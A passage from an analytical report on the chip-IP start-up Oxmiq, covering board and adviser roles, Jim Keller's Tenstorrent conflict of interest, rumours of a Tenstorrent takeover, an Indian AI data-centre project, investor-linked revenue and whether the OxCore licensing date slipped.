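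Oxmiq says Valluri "Bob" Rao, a retired Intel Fellow who worked on manufacturing processes, joined as an adviser. Peddie says he joined the board. Oxmiq's account is more likely to be right, and The Next Web also calls him an adviser. Unlike a director, an adviser normally has no vote on company decisions and no legal duties to shareholders. Rao's experience could still be very useful, because near-memory compute depends on how chips are manufactured and stacked as well as on their logic.

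Keller's appointment brings Oxmiq expertise and attention, but he has conflicting interests. He runs Tenstorrent, which licenses its own AI cores. Peddie and Los Gatan report that Tenstorrent invested in Oxmiq's seed round, although the launch release names only MediaTek as an investor and presents Tenstorrent as a software partner. If Tenstorrent does own shares, it benefits from Oxmiq's success even though it loses any customer that picks Oxmiq's design over a Tenstorrent core.

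Oxmiq can handle this by asking Keller to leave the room when the board discusses such customers. The US Clayton Act also generally bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations, but it exempts companies whose competing sales are small. Oxmiq probably qualifies now but might not if its licensing business grew.

Keller praised Oxmiq for creating an open architecture that developers "can build on and own". That sounds closer to open source than to what Oxmiq has announced. A licensee might own the chip it builds and any changes it makes, depending on the contract, but Oxmiq would normally still own the core.

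### Did anyone buy Tenstorrent?

Tenstorrent was still independent in October 2026, with Keller in charge. Takeover reports began in June, when Bloomberg reported that the company had held early talks with Intel and Qualcomm, according to The Next Web's *Intel and Qualcomm circle Tenstorrent as the NVIDIA-alternative trade comes due*. None of the companies had begun negotiating a deal. *Qualcomm mulls taking over Jim Keller's Tenstorrent, report claims* (Shilov, 2026) gave a reported value of $8 billion to $10 billion for a Qualcomm deal.

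At a media event in Tokyo in early July, Keller denied that Tenstorrent had been in acquisition talks with Qualcomm and said the company was concentrating on its own business, including licensing (Farooque, 2026, *Qualcomm's Tenstorrent Deal Looks Less Likely*). His denial doesn't necessarily contradict Bloomberg, since executives can discuss an idea without regarding it as acquisition talks. A few days earlier, Liang (2026), in *Tenstorrent's Jim Keller says startup will outpace Cerebras as AI chip competition*, had described Keller as courting both Intel and Qualcomm for licensing deals and acquisitions. Outsiders could easily have confused licensing talks with acquisition talks.

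Tenstorrent raised $1.5 billion at a $6.2 billion valuation on 19 October, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Chip legend Jim Keller's Tenstorrent raises $1.5B to expand its open compute*. The price suggests that Tenstorrent had no firm offer of at least $8 billion by then, because investors would probably have paid more if it had.

This outcome is mostly good for Oxmiq. A buyer might have ended the work on OxPython or asked Keller to leave Oxmiq's board. Oxmiq would also have found it harder to share customer plans with a director who worked for Intel or Qualcomm. But Tenstorrent now has about 43 times as much new money as Oxmiq raised in its Series A, and it can spend some of that on cores that compete with OxCore.

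### The data-centre project in India

AM Intelligence Labs is Oxmiq's most visible client. Its parent, AM Group, was started by the founders of the Indian renewable-energy company Greenko. The planned size of its AI project grew from 1 to 5 gigawatts in less than six months.

| Date in 2026 | Stated size | Stated schedule |
|---|---|---|
| January | 1 gigawatt | First capacity in 2028, all of it by 2030 |
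| March | 1 gigawatt at first, 2 gigawatts by 2030 | First capacity by the end of 2027 |
| July | 5 gigawatts, including a 3-gigawatt computing platform | None given |

The January figures come from a memorandum of understanding with the government of Uttar Pradesh. AM Group (2026) put the cost at about $25 billion and planned to install roughly 500,000 high-performance chips. At the same cost per gigawatt, the 5-gigawatt version would cost about $125 billion. The July release doesn't specify where the extra capacity would go, how AM Group would pay for it or whether the 3-gigawatt platform includes the 2 gigawatts announced in March.

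A memorandum of understanding usually records an intention and doesn't commit anyone to build. In March, OXMIQ Labs described the first phase as "in active execution", which could mean anything from design and land preparation to construction. Specific projects still depended on definitive agreements. There appears to be no independent public confirmation of buildings or installed computers, so it is safer to treat all the capacity as planned.

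The project is a poor fit for OxCore at first. A licensee that signed in January 2027 could hardly have chips before August 2028, so any computers installed by the end of 2027 will need processors from another company. OxCore could still be ready for later phases, where a royalty of $250 on 500,000 chips would bring Oxmiq $125 million.

Oxmiq is currently designing the system architecture, hardware roadmap and supply-chain strategy. This is paid advice or something close to it, though neither company has disclosed a fee. Peddie argues that the project lets Oxmiq work on the whole path from electricity to tokens before it has its own chips. That is a benefit because few chip start-ups see in detail what a large data centre needs.

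But Oxmiq has an obvious conflict of interest when it helps a client choose processors, because it is developing one of the options. AM Intelligence Labs may be more willing to accept Oxmiq's recommendation of its own products because it now owns part of the company and would gain if OxCore succeeded. A licence from AM Intelligence Labs would still be an important step for Oxmiq, but less convincing than one from a company with no stake.

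### Where the revenue comes from

Christa attributes the software revenue Oxmiq reported in August 2025 to software licences. The "customer engagements" mentioned in the July 2026 release could refer to software, engineering advice or early work with possible licensees.

PC Gamer assumed that Tenstorrent had paid for some of the software in 2025, a sensible guess because OxPython was to run on Tenstorrent's chips first. If that is right, and if Tenstorrent did join the seed round, part of Oxmiq's first revenue came from one of its own shareholders. Tenstorrent would still have had a commercial reason to buy, since it needs software that makes its chips easier to use, but the purchase wouldn't be good evidence that companies without a stake in Oxmiq will pay.

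| Company | Connection with Oxmiq's business | Financial tie |
|---|---|---|
| Tenstorrent | OxPython runs on its chips | Reported seed investor |
| AM Intelligence Labs | Receives data-centre advice | Series A investor |
| MediaTek | No published contract | Seed and Series A investor |
| Mihira | Uses or plans to use Oxmiq's technology for film production | Partly owned by Oxmiq |

Mihira is probably not a licensee of Oxmiq's GPU design, although TechIntelPro reported in 2025 that Mihira used Oxmiq's "GPU IP" in its film platform. Mihira makes film technology, not chips, and OxCore was not available for licensing at the time. Oxmiq said it would support Mihira with "agentic and GPU IP technologies", which more likely meant software and future plans. Koduri also co-founded Mihira, so the arrangement would be weak evidence of outside demand in any case.

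Start-ups often find their first customers among their investors, who have already studied the product and want it to succeed. When Arm began in 1990 as a joint venture that included Apple, Apple already wanted Arm's processor for its Newton handheld computer. Oxmiq's investors could also become customers, but none has announced a product that would use OxCore.

### When was OxCore supposed to be ready?

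TechIntelPro and AllMind AI both report that Oxmiq plans to license OxCore and OxQuilt in the first half of 2026. Oxmiq's launch release invites licensing enquiries but gives no date. TechIntelPro's article is credited to Business Wire, which distributed the release, while AllMind AI was summarizing the EE Times interview with Koduri. The date most likely came from that interview, and the two matching reports make it fairly credible, but Oxmiq didn't set it as a deadline in its own announcements.

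Oxmiq's later statements are consistent with a delay. In March 2026 it said that OxCapsule and OxPython offered "immediate optimization", while OxCore and OxQuilt provided a "roadmap", a term companies don't usually use for finished products. On 1 July, the day after the supposed deadline, the first designs were still unfinished, according to SiliconANGLE.

Both accounts could be accurate if "licensable" meant only that Oxmiq was ready to sign contracts. Licensors often give early customers an unfinished design and update it as work continues, so Oxmiq could have offered a licence in June even though OxCore was incomplete. But a company planning an expensive tape-out would still need the finished version, with its tests and documentation. Oxmiq missed the date if "licensable" means that this finished version was available, which is the more useful definition.

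It is also unclear whether the software arrived on time. OxCapsule and OxPython were both due through partners by late 2025. Oxmiq has since demonstrated OxPython, but a demonstration isn't a general release, and it hasn't published a list of customers who use either product.

### Could there be a licensee that nobody has named?

A company could have licensed Oxmiq's design without disclosing it. Chip companies often keep suppliers secret until they launch a product, because their choice of core can reveal what they are designing. In July Oxmiq said it was working with semiconductor companies, cloud providers that specialise in AI, system builders and robotics companies. Some of them may be testing OxCore on an FPGA under confidentiality agreements.

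If Oxmiq had signed a licence, it would have had a strong reason to say so when it announced the round. It could have kept the customer anonymous with a phrase such as "a leading chip company" and still answered the main doubt about the business. Oxmiq instead said that it was moving "from architecture to customer integration", which suggests that integration was beginning or still ahead.

The lack of a tape-out by December is much less surprising. A customer that signed on the day of the July announcement would have had only five months to design a chip, far less than even OpenAI needed. The lack of a named licensee is more informative, because signing a contract takes far less time than building a chip. Most likely, several companies are evaluating OxCore, perhaps including some of Oxmiq's investors, but no customer has yet committed to manufacturing it.
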